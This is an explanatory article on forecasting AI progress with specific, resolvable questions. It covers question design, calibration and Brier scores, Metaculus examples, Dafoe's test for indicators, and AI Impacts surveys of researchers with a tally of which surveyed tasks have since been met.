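# Forecasting AI progress with specific, answerable questions about particular technologies

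## What a question about a specific technology is

One way to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is to predict whether a certain kind of system will reach a given score, win a given contest or do a given physical job by a given date. When the date arrives, anyone can compare the forecast with what happened. These questions are narrower than the question of when machines will match people at everything. Forecasting websites, surveys of AI researchers and individual bloggers have used them since about 2016.

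### From a vague question to an answerable one

Metaculus' *FAQ*, the guide to a website that scores people's forecasts, says readers should be able to agree, both before and after the event, whether an outcome satisfies a question's terms. "When will AI understand language?" fails this test because two people could watch the same machine hold the same conversation and disagree about whether it understood. To become specific and answerable, the question needs a task, a threshold, a rule about which systems count, a date and a source that decides the outcome.

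The Winograd schema is one candidate for the task. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz define it in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* as a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words and contain an ambiguity that is resolved in opposite ways. In the best-known example, the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they "feared" or "advocated" violence. "They" means the councilmen with "feared" and the demonstrators with "advocated". Grammar doesn't determine which is meant, so a program has to use some knowledge of how councils and demonstrators behave.

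The threshold could be 90% correct on a fixed set of these pairs. A fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule is called a benchmark, and most questions about AI software use one.

The answer to a question can depend on which systems count. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues) reports that a number of systems had passed 90% accuracy by 2019. These were large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, which their developers had then fine-tuned (trained further) on problems of the same kind. That evidence settles the question if fine-tuning is allowed; otherwise, someone has to find a different result.

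Dates and sources must be defined with the same care. Metaculus interprets "before 2010" as before 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2010. It accepts journalistic and academic articles as credible sources, along with public information from organizations with specific knowledge of the matter, and it generally rejects unsourced claims on blogs and social media. The finished question might be: "Before 2020, will an academic paper report that a computer program, fine-tuned or not, answered at least 90% of a fixed set of Winograd schemas correctly without human help?" The written rules that decide the answer are called the resolution criteria. A question resolves when those rules give it a definite answer, and this one would have resolved Yes.

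It is also much narrower than the question about understanding language. Someone who learns that the answer is Yes has learned only about pronouns in a particular test set. In IEEE Spectrum, the roboticist Benjie Holson similarly warns that people who watch a robot fold laundry may feel that the same techniques could do anything, but he thinks they cannot.

### Three forms of question

Most questions ask what a score or quantity will be on a given date, whether an event will happen by a given date, or when an event will happen.

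| Form | Vision | Language | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score or quantity on a date | What share of a fixed set of photographs will the best system label correctly on 1 January 2028? | What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema Challenge? | How many humanoid robots for domestic tasks will firms have sold worldwide before 2031? |
| Yes or no, by a date | Will AI that has seen one labelled picture of a new object recognise it in real scenes by 2026? | Will programs outdo people on most recognised speech recognition benchmarks by the end of 2017? | Will a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video cost under 20,000 US dollars before 2030? |
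| Date of an event | When will AI turn a video into a 3D model good enough to film the scene from a new angle? | When will a program reach a BLEU score of 45 on English-French translation? | When will the general public judge a humanoid robot indistinguishable from a human? |

The photograph question is invented. The other two vision questions paraphrase items from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, whose answers Scott Alexander later graded in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The speech question comes from a list of personal forecasts that Brundage (2018) graded in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*. The rest appeared on Metaculus.

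The full title of the translation question is about parity with professional translators, but its resolution criteria require only a score about five points lower. The score is BLEU, which automatically measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. Metaculus' *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"* (2017) put professional work at about 50. The state of the art, meaning the best credible result published so far, stood at 40.56. The question's author chose 45, about halfway between the two.

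### Forecast distributions

The forecast for a yes-or-no question is a single probability. For the question about the robot under 20,000 dollars, Metaculus showed 45% in October 2025 and 74% in July 2026.

A question about a number or a date calls for a forecast distribution, which spreads probability over all the possible answers. By December 2024, 63 people had forecast on Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created* (2023), a question about a robot that the public would take for a human. Together they put a quarter of their probability before 2037 (the 25th percentile), half before February 2050 (the median, or 50th percentile) and three quarters before the middle of 2073 (the 75th percentile). They put 13.2% after 2100. A headline saying that forecasters expect such a robot in 2050 would misreport them because it would leave out this uncertainty.

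Questions about quantities work the same way. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) gave a median of 4.7 million domestic humanoids sold before 2031, with the middle half of the distribution between 1.6 and 11.3 million. On Metaculus' *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, 77 people gave a median of 88.67, with the middle half between 81.68 and 92.95. That question resolved as Ambiguous, so the forecasts were never compared with a result.

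A probability distribution over dates also answers yes-or-no questions about whether an event will happen by a given date. If the 25th percentile is 2037, the chance of the event before 2037 is 25%. People's answers to the two kinds of question are not always consistent. Alexander notes that in the 2016 survey, researchers who named the year with a 50% chance of AI classifying images said 2020, while researchers who gave the chance of it by 2026 also said 50%. These answers are consistent only if there is no chance of AI first reaching this ability between 2020 and 2026.

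### Calibration and the Brier score

A single event rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, her forecast may still have been right, because events with that probability fail to happen three times in ten. Checking her probabilities therefore takes many forecasts. She is well calibrated if the events she puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities she gives.

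Brundage had eleven forecasts to mark, after leaving out one that was not yet due and one that depended on another. He had given five of them a 60% probability, and three of those came true, which matches perfect calibration. Only one of the three he put at 70% came true. He put one each at 80%, 90% and 95%, and all three came true. Eleven forecasts are far too few to establish much about any forecaster.

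Calibration is not enough, though. Someone who answers 50% to every question, when half the answers turn out to be Yes, is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the likely events from the unlikely ones. Forecasts on yes-or-no questions are therefore usually judged by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 10% forecast scores (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81, if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A confident forecast therefore scores much better than a 50% forecast when it is right and much worse when it is wrong.

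Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*. Her expected squared error is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on her report. The second is zero if she reports what she believes and grows as *q* moves away from *p* in either direction. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The unsquared error isn't proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would expect an error of 0.42 if she reported 70% but only 0.30 if she reported 100%.

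Brundage calculated his Brier score as 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time. His printed sum has twelve terms, and the extra one appears to be the dependent forecast that he says he excluded. Without it, the score is 0.21. He also admits that one forecast was a "freebie", a 95% chance that nobody would build human-level AI during 2017. Without both forecasts, the score is 0.23. A Brier score therefore means little unless one knows how hard the questions were, and it is fairest to compare forecasters who answered the same questions.

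He still learned within a year that all his misses had overestimated progress, and that his extrapolations of measured trends had done better than the forecasts he had based on a few optimistic experts.

### Feasible and achieved

Some questions are about what a laboratory could do, and others are about what somebody has done. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when each of 39 tasks would become feasible. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, and told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. A task counts as achieved only once somebody has done it and made the result public. The translation question is about achievement because it requires a credible research paper.

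A public success proves that a task was feasible, probably for some time beforehand, but the lack of one proves very little. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2020 for AI beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and no program had done it when Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023. The game may have been harder than it looked, or the well-funded labs may have had other priorities. Grading feasibility forecasts against public achievements will therefore tend to make them look too early, even if they were right.

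Those researchers were domain experts, people who work in the field the question is about. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts in AI research may lack general forecasting skill. Superforecasters are generalists with an unusually good record on earlier questions, though they may know little about the subject. The term comes from Philip Tetlock, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone who registers and publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

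### Why forecasters turned to narrow questions

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, knows of around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Hardly any of them can help a reader judge which forecasters to trust, because a forecast for 2050 can't be checked until 2050. Alexander cites an old joke known as Platt's Law, that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about thirty years away, which is soon enough to interest the audience but late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired.

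Narrow questions are settled sooner than broad ones, sometimes much sooner than expected. In September 2025 Holson set robot makers fifteen household challenges, such as opening a door with a key and hanging up a buttoned shirt, and expected them to last for years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company Physical Intelligence completed eleven within months, so everyone could soon see that his expectation was wrong.

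Once enough questions have resolved, forecasters have a track record. Alexander reports an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 points on the AI questions. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, but Alexander points out that the site may also pick harder questions about AI, or that its users may know other subjects better.

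Forecasting a measurable target is an older idea than any of these projects. In 1995 the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. AI Impacts wrote a list of fairly well-specified tasks for its 2016 survey. Metaculus' *When will AI arrive?* introduced the site's "AI Milestones" series in 2017, which launched with sixteen questions on topics including autonomous trucks and taxis, speech transcription, poker, StarCraft 2 and the annual Winograd competition. Metaculus wanted to track how the forecasts changed over time and to weight them by each person's record on resolved questions.

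*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a Delphi study to propose a research programme for AI forecasting. In a Delphi study, experts answer in writing, see a summary of everyone's answers and then give ratings. The researchers invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 gave ratings. The researchers suggested that most earlier forecasts had failed, perhaps because they aimed at general machine intelligence, for which no measure of progress existed. One question the experts proposed was how to break abstract AI technologies into targets that are easier to forecast. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated it 4.11 for importance and 3.64 for feasibility, both above average. They rated the question of how to validate AI forecasts against historical data or near-term results most important, at 4.62. They also considered it important to ask how effective long-term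 forecasting could be, at 4.10, but rated that question the least feasible to answer, at 2.13.

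## What makes a question forecastable: lessons from a database of 76 questions

Writing and testing a single question about AI progress with an answer anyone can check can take many hours, according to *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, a series of Effective Altruism Forum posts by Terraform (a username) and Ben Goldhaber. In 2019 they released a database of 76 questions about AI progress, free for any forecasting project to use. The database grew out of their work on Metaculus' AI questions. They also added questions from elsewhere, but often had to spend a long time improving the resolution criteria.

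Each question has resolution criteria, a category and a "robustness" rating, which is the authors' estimate of how well the question avoids the usual mistakes. They list six of these and say that most earlier public attempts at AI questions made them, as did many of their own.

### Six ways a question can fail

The simplest mistake is using an ambiguous term, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), Sempere mentions a fellow forecaster who knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI".

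Underspecified criteria are clear about some outcomes but don't cover others. Suppose a question resolves Yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. If an article finds that it makes fewer errors in human-resources meetings but more almost everywhere else, the criteria don't determine how the question should resolve.

A spurious resolution satisfies a question's wording but not its intent. For example, a question about whether any government will nationalise an AI lab might resolve Yes if the US government took over General Motors to rescue car manufacturing, because General Motors has a division that researches self-driving cars.

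A threshold that is too strict or too easy can also spoil a question. Machines might be able to do 99.999% of jobs long before they can do 100%, because of a few odd jobs, such as "underwater basket weaving", from which we would learn nothing about AI. Whether the world would spend less than 100 trillion dollars on AI research in 2021 was too obvious to need a forecast, but a threshold between 30 billion and 1 trillion dollars might have been worth asking about.

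Scoring can reward a forecaster for saying something she doesn't believe. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the world will end next year. If it does, nobody will be around to score her, so only her score if the world survives matters. A forecast of 10% would then get a Brier score of 0.01 and a forecast of 1% would get 0.0001, where lower is better, so she would do best by entering the lowest number the website accepts. The Brier score encourages honesty only if the forecaster expects to be scored whichever way the question resolves. Sempere gives a milder example, a question about whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. A prize for correctly answering Yes would be worth little to someone who was already that rich, so forecasters have an incentive to answer No.

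The remaining mistake is harder to spot because the wording may be fine. Terraform and Goldhaber call it a trivial pathway, meaning that the answer depends mostly on something other than what the question was meant to track. One of their examples asks how much practice the best program in 2020 would need to learn the video game Dota 2. A forecaster could do well by guessing whether OpenAI would build another Dota program, without knowing anything about how machines learn.

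### Dafoe's test of an indicator

Questions like the Dota one are poor indicators. An indicator is a nearer, checkable event whose outcome changes the probability of a later, larger one. Allan Dafoe sets out a test for indicators in an appendix to the Future of Humanity Institute's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). Under this test, the target should nearly always be reached (Y) if the important event is happening or close (E), and nearly never otherwise, so P(Y given E) and P(not Y given not E) should both be close to 1.

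An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Let E be the arrival by 2035 of household robots that can do most chores, and suppose a forecaster gives E a 20% chance. She is considering two targets for 2033, one that a robot completes twenty chores in homes it has never seen, and the other that a robot beats a human in a televised cleaning contest.

| | Chores in unseen homes | Televised contest |
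|---|---|---|
| P(Y given E) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| P(not Y given not E) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Chance of E if the target is reached | 83% | 23% |
| Chance of E if the target is missed | 1% | 17% |

To get the last two rows, imagine 1,000 possible futures, 200 of them with E. Robots complete the chores in 190 of those 200 and in 40 of the other 800, so E holds in 190 of the 230 futures where they succeed, or 83%. Robots win the contest in 120 of the 200 futures with E and in 400 of the 800 without it, so E holds in only 120 of the 520 futures where they win. The forecaster started at 20% and would end at 23% after a win or 17% without one, so she'd have learned almost nothing. The contest result can mislead either way, because a firm might win by rehearsing in the studio kitchen, and capable robots might never compete because no broadcaster holds the contest.

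"Close to 1" is a stricter requirement when the event is unlikely. If the forecaster had initially given E a 2% chance, then out of 1,000 futures, robots would complete the chores in 19 of the 20 with E and in 49 of the 980 without it. Reaching the target would then raise the chance of E to only 28%, even with the better indicator.

Dafoe has five other requirements. Targets should bear on achievements that matter for the economy, security or later technical progress. They should be specified clearly enough that nobody has to ask afterwards what the question meant. They should have a real chance of happening soon, because a forecaster learns little when a set of 1% events fails to happen. Dafoe allows that a long shot can be worthwhile if one person takes it much more seriously than everyone else. Success at forecasting the targets should predict success at longer-range forecasting, a property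 he calls "epistemically temporally fractal". Finally, the targets should be informative as a set, so that the answer to one doesn't follow from the answer to another.

These requirements can conflict. A sales figure or a test score is easy to specify, but targets closer to what people care about are usually more open to dispute.

### Angry Birds and who bothers to try

In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a slingshot at structures that protect pigs. A program has to predict how piles of wood, ice and stone will fall, which is hard for a computer even though a child can do it easily. Researchers have held an annual contest for such programs since 2012, using levels that are new to the programs.

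Terraform and Goldhaber give the example of asking when a program would surpass humans at the game without any hardcoded knowledge. A forecaster who looked into it would find that the contest attracted little active interest and that results had even got worse over the years. The forecast would therefore depend on whether anyone with enough money and skill decided to work on the game, and hardly at all on progress in simulating physics, which is what makes the game interesting.

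The Angry Birds contest's past results could mislead forecasters. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) reports that half of the human participants beat the best program in 2013 and a third did in 2014. In 2015 and 2016, the winning program ranked in the top eighth of the human participants. Anyone who extended this trend would have expected a program to win soon. The 70 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016) gave AI a 60% chance of winning.

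The organisers then made the levels much harder. Of the 45 people who played in 2017, 44 beat all four programs, and the best human scored 178,290 points to the best program's 73,540. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that programs had been improving on traditional levels but failed on those that needed a creative first shot. The 60% forecast scores 0.36, worse than a forecast of 50%. To do better, a forecaster needed to guess both what the organisers would do and how good the programs were.

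Wolter, Haase and Kirsch (2023), in *AI Birds*, thought existing techniques could not master the game. Although their program had won the contest three times, they were pessimistic about any program coming close to human performance in the near future. They blamed designs that pass information through a fixed series of steps and can't reconsider a bad plan. But the paper also contains evidence that the problem was neglected. Their program depended heavily on student projects and theses, and teams that relied on machine learning had quit after poor results. The contest's software runs in real time, so those teams couldn't quickly collect the practice games that machine learning needs. A rich laboratory might have paid for a faster copy of the game, but *AI Birds* describes no such attempt.

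General-purpose models later made some progress without being trained for the contest. *DeepPHY* (2025) tested 17 vision-language models on a collection of physical puzzles. The best model solved 41% of its Angry Birds levels, compared with 65% for a human player and 18% for random shots. In October 2025, Metaculus still had an open question about when AI would surpass the best human players, with a median forecast of 31 January 2026.

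A forecast can also change how hard people try. AI Impacts' *Atari early* notes that the contest's website cited the 2016 survey of AI researchers as pressure to do better.

### Three routes to Yes on high-school mathematics

One question in the database is whether a neural network, a program that learns from examples, would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. It is based on a 2019 paper from the AI company DeepMind. The researchers generated problems by computer, which gave them more training examples and control over the difficulty, as Synced's *DeepMind AI Flunks High School Math Test* (2019) explains. On a standard school exam, the networks got only 14 of 40 questions right, according to ZDNet's *AI ain't no A student*, which is 35%, or half the required score.

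Terraform and Goldhaber rate its robustness as high because the question can resolve Yes in three ways, even though it looks vulnerable to several of the six mistakes.

The first is a credible report of a neural network scoring at least 70% on the task suite from the DeepMind paper. This is less ambiguous than "a high school mathematics exam", which could mean any of thousands of exams. Some ambiguity remains because the researchers used both generated problems and a school exam, and a network could do much better on one than on the other.

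The second route lets the question resolve Yes when nobody has built such a network, if a council of experts judges it 95% likely that a competent lab could build one if it tried. This fixes the Angry Birds problem by asking what is feasible as well as what someone has achieved.

The third covers the possibility that researchers stop using DeepMind's problems and report results on another test instead. In that case, the question resolves Yes if the council is 95% confident that a result on the other test is equally impressive.

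The 95% threshold makes the council cautious. If its members thought a competent lab had a 90% chance of success, the question would resolve No by the second route. Forecasters therefore have to predict how confident the council will be, which isn't quite the same as predicting whether the technology works.

All three routes lead to Yes, so the second and third protect against a No that underrates progress, but not against a Yes that overrates it. Terraform and Goldhaber acknowledge this risk, noting that choosing the system with the best benchmark score also favours systems that fit the benchmark without mastering the underlying skill. They say they have no good default way of dealing with this.

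Part of the problem is that the best of many scores can be high by luck. Suppose ten programs would each get 65% of all possible questions right, and each takes a separate test of 100 questions. Any one of them has about a 17% chance of scoring 70 or more, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 85%. A question about whether the best score will reach 70% would probably resolve Yes, even though no program could get 70% of all possible questions right. A longer test would help, as would retesting the winner on new questions.

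A system can also score well because it has practised on the test, and retesting it on the same problems doesn't fix this. In the 2017 Angry Birds contest, AngryBNU did reasonably well on levels that its makers had been able to study in advance but scored zero on the new ones. *DeepPHY* reports a similar case from a billiards simulator, where one model achieved a perfect score by hitting the ball as hard as possible along the most direct path to a pocket. The simulator had no randomness, so the model could repeat whatever had happened to work. The benchmark may also contain errors that are discovered only after people have made their forecasts.

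### What the remedies cost

The mathematics question depends on experts to judge events that never took place. Terraform and Goldhaber illustrate this with the board game Othello. Someone in 2000 might have forecast that by 2020 a program would have become superhuman at Othello purely by playing against itself. Terraform and Goldhaber think that the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, could very plausibly have done this, but that nobody had bothered to try. The forecaster would lose points despite being right about the technology. Terraform and Goldhaber would instead ask whether, given the technology of 2020 and a fixed budget, one could be more than 95% confident of success.

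The drawback is that no experiment checks the experts' answer. If they share a mistaken belief about what is easy, the question resolves wrongly and forecasters who made the same mistake score well.

Relying on one judge makes this worse. *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, resolves to its author's probability that four months of one engineer's time would have been enough if nobody runs the comparison. If the author thinks the chance is 80%, the question resolves at 80%, whereas the database's rule would resolve it to No. This preserves the uncertainty, but traders have to predict one person's opinion. The author promises not to trade on the question, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

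Clauses about similar benchmarks also need judges. If a question concerns Dota 2 and researchers move on to a new version of the game, someone has to decide how a program's results on the new version compare with those of OpenAI's earlier program. "Equally impressive" has no unit of measurement, so two experts may disagree about it in good faith.

Terraform and Goldhaber set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteer researchers with technical knowledge of AI, to supply the judges. Any forecasting project could send it questions, and their organisation, Parallel, would choose among the requests if there were too many. They hoped to add members and suggested picking judges at random for each verdict. The council could also settle questions that don't depend on an event, such as how plausible a named evaluator will find a research plan three years from now. Its founders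 recognise that forecasters might study the evaluator's opinions instead of the subject, so they want evaluators whose views are harder to predict than the facts. Experts also have limited time, and volunteers may lose interest before a ten-year question is settled.

A shared dictionary reduces the need for judgement by fixing the meaning of terms in advance. Parallel's *AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) lets question writers tag a question with the dictionary's version number, so later changes to a definition don't alter old questions. The dictionary defines a job as automatable if a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee, with at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. By this definition, lift operators were automatable in 2019 but ambulance drivers were not.

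A precise definition may still be wrong for a particular purpose. Under a definition that ignores cost, a machine could qualify even if it cost 500 million dollars a year to replace a worker paid 50,000. Such a definition may suit a question about what is technically possible, but it would badly mislead anyone worried about unemployment.

The case for the dictionary is that forecasting AI might take many questions. Terraform and Goldhaber guess that AI Impacts would need to estimate between 1,400 and 42,000 uncertain claims to accomplish its mission. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting tournament, answered about 500 questions in four years. If each question takes hours, reusable definitions would save a lot of work. But somebody has to maintain them, and in September 2025 the home page of Parallel's dictionary still listed the launch version, v0.3.0, as the latest release.

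Software may now do some of this work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write and resolve varied questions. Earlier automated systems had mostly relied on regular data such as weather reports and share prices. Cheaper questions would weaken the economic case for a dictionary, though people would still need to decide which questions were worth asking.

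### Questions that inform no decision

Sempere doubts that many AI questions are worth asking, however well written they are. He thinks a forecast is most valuable when someone commissions it to inform a decision. For example, a person deciding whether to found a company could look up how often start-ups succeed, estimate her own chances and compare the expected earnings with those from staying in her job.

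He contrasts this with Metaculus' tournament on AI progress. Its first questions included how many papers on language processing would appear on a research website by 2030, and what share of the US economy would come from software and information services. He can't see what decision would depend on the answers. He finds this odd because modern forecasting research began as an attempt to improve American intelligence reports, which did inform decisions.

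Sempere suggests asking whether particular lines of AI safety research will succeed, or whether funders will renew their grants to particular organisations. He concedes that these might be worse forecasting questions. Whether a research agenda has succeeded is a matter of opinion, so the question would need a council to judge it, with the drawbacks that brings.

One reply is that some questions help build a general picture of the field, or a "holistic understanding" in Sempere's words, which people can then use in decisions that nobody had in mind when the questions were written. This is a good defence of a set of questions chosen to cover different routes to an important outcome, as Dafoe recommends, but a weaker defence of any one question. For example, the number of language papers could double because AI had improved or because more students were looking for jobs, so it isn't clear what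 to conclude from a doubling. One way to judge how informative a question is would be to ask forecasters for its value of information, meaning how much they expect its answer to change their forecast on another question, as McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues do in *Conditional Trees*.

Someone also has to put the general picture together. Sempere has often found in-depth reports containing predictions more useful than predictions alone, but he says forecasters rarely write them. Forecasting websites pay badly or not at all, so most forecasters are hobbyists who spend little time on each question. Many scoring rules also discourage them from sharing what they know, since helping a rival can lower their own ranking. Projects also tend to end when the person running them leaves.

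He still thinks forecasting compares tolerably well with the alternatives, such as deferring to prominent intellectuals. He and several colleagues also wrote a long list of AI questions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They marked some for forecasters, some for research institutes, and some for people to collect the data.

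## Dates for 39 tasks in surveys of AI researchers

Terraform and Goldhaber wanted a small council of experts to judge whether a task had become feasible. AI Impacts instead asked hundreds, and later thousands, of AI researchers to predict when each task on a list would become feasible. Its surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 used nearly the same wording, so comparing the answers shows how researchers' expectations changed.

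### The tasks and the respondents

The list first appeared in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016). It had 32 tasks, including translation, phone banking, video games, folding laundry and proving theorems.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked about the listed tasks in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21%) responded. Each respondent saw only some of the tasks, so the forecast for each task is based on answers from 24 to 52 people.

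The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. For 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals and offered them $50 each, after a trial showed that payment brought in more responses. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the invitations reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Seven of the 39 tasks on the 2023 list were new, including wiring a house, building a website that takes payments and fine-tuning a language model, all without human help beyond the initial instructions. Each person gave dates for four tasks, which produced about 250 estimates per task.

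Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague to avoid attracting only enthusiasts. Just 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would match people at everything. This suggests that the sample wasn't biased towards enthusiasts, but it also means that most of the forecasts came from people who hadn't studied the question closely.

### How checkable the tasks are

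AI Impacts calls its tasks "relatively well specified", which is true of some of them. One of these is to "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition", a mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The contest has a fixed set of problems, a maximum mark and published results, so it only remains to settle who marks the program's answers and how long it may take.

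Another task is to "compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40". The words "good enough" make this harder to check, even though a chart exists. A computer's song might be good enough but never reach the chart because no record company promoted it. A poor song could also reach the chart because people were curious about a computer's song, which would be a spurious resolution of the kind that Terraform and Goldhaber describe.

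A third task is to "give good answers in natural language to factual questions" that have no definite correct answer, such as what causes the demographic transition. The wording does not specify who decides whether an answer is good.

None of the tasks has full resolution criteria. That doesn't harm a survey of opinion, but anyone who later grades the forecasts must supply the missing rules, and the grades will partly depend on the rules they choose.

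### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a probability and a year for each task. Half of them estimated how many years it would take until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance of the task becoming feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

The researchers then turned each person's three points into a full forecast by fitting a gamma distribution. Gamma distributions are a family of curves that begin at zero, rise to a single peak (or sometimes fall from the start) and have a long tail on the right. Two numbers determine the curve. The shape controls how lopsided it is, and the scale stretches it over a longer or shorter time. A computer searched for the values that minimized the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. The researchers then averaged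 everyone's probabilities for each year.

Suppose three people give the following invented answers.

| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Ben | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Carol | 30 | 100 | 230 |

A gamma distribution with a shape of 2 matches all three people's answers to within about one percentage point if the scale is 6 years for Ann, 18 for Ben and 60 for Carol. With that shape and a scale of *s*, the chance that the task becomes feasible within *t* years is 1 − (1 + *t*/*s*)e^(−*t*/*s*). At 28 years, this gives 95% for Ann, 46% for Ben and 8% for Carol. The average is 50%, so the group's median is 28 years.

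Averaging the three people's medians would have given 47 years because Carol's was so high. The problem is much worse in the real survey, since some people answered "never", which the researchers entered as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that the typical respondent gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 20 years, while the mean answer was 1,310 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because the most anyone can do to lower the group's probability for a given year is to answer 0%.

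### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how much these choices matter. He first criticizes the gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass exactly through all three of a respondent's points. As a result, the fit changes some people's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. But when he replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three points, the group forecast hardly changed.

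The choice between the mean and the median matters more. Adamczewski took the median of people's probabilities for each year instead of the mean. In the invented example, the median is always Ben's probability.

| Chance that the task is feasible | Mean of probabilities | Median of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 28 years | 30 years |
| 80% | 90 years | 54 years |

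The two methods give nearly the same 50% date but very different dates for the other probabilities. The mean reaches 20% early because Ann is confident that the task is near, and it reaches 80% late because Carol thinks it is far away. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the survey. He prefers the median, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

The wide curve from the mean better represents respondents' ignorance if they disagree because nobody knows the answer, but the median is safer if a few of them misunderstood the question or typed nonsense. Neither method is very informative when opinion splits into camps, as it did when researchers were asked about the automation of all jobs. One large group thought this almost certain by 2100 and another thought it almost impossible, so an average of 50% would match hardly anyone's view.

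Adamczewski also objects to how Grace and colleagues show uncertainty. The narrow band around the group forecast in their plots shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but a casual reader might think that most researchers' views fall inside it. He suggests plotting the middle half of individual forecasts instead. For the automation of all tasks or jobs by 2048, these range from a 1% to a 60% chance.

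### What happened to the tasks

In 2016, respondents gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. That period ended in 2026.

In the 2023 survey, all but six of the 39 tasks were forecast to have at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, which puts their median dates at 2033 or earlier. The exceptions were working out the physical laws of a virtual world (12 years), replicating a machine learning paper (12), wiring a house (17), researching and writing a machine learning paper (19), proving publishable theorems (22) and solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27). In a January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that there were four exceptions but listed six. They gave the number as six in the version published in October 2025.

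The games are the easiest tasks to grade. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook reported that their program Pluribus had beaten elite professionals at six-player poker. Every player began each hand with the same number of chips, unlike in a tournament such as the World Series of Poker. The same year, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft 2 players on the official online ladder. But the task was to beat the best players half the time using only video of the screen, and AlphaStar received data about the game's units directly from the software. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

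In the other fields, OpenAI reported in 2023 that its language model GPT-4 earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, a test for high-school students that includes essays. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human scored 90. In computer vision, a method called NeRF, published in 2020, learns a scene from photographs and produces realistic views from new positions. It works well for angles close to those in the photographs, but the task requires a substantially different angle, such as another route through a house.

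In the table, "disputed" means that a result satisfies the task on one reading of its wording but not on another.

| Task | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2023 survey | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a history essay that earns high grades at school | 2026 | By 2033 | Met | GPT-4, 2023 |
| Turn a short video into a 3D model and film it from a new angle | 2028 | By 2033 | Disputed | NeRF, 2020 |
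| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | By 2033 | Unmet | Metaculus' question was still open in October 2025 |
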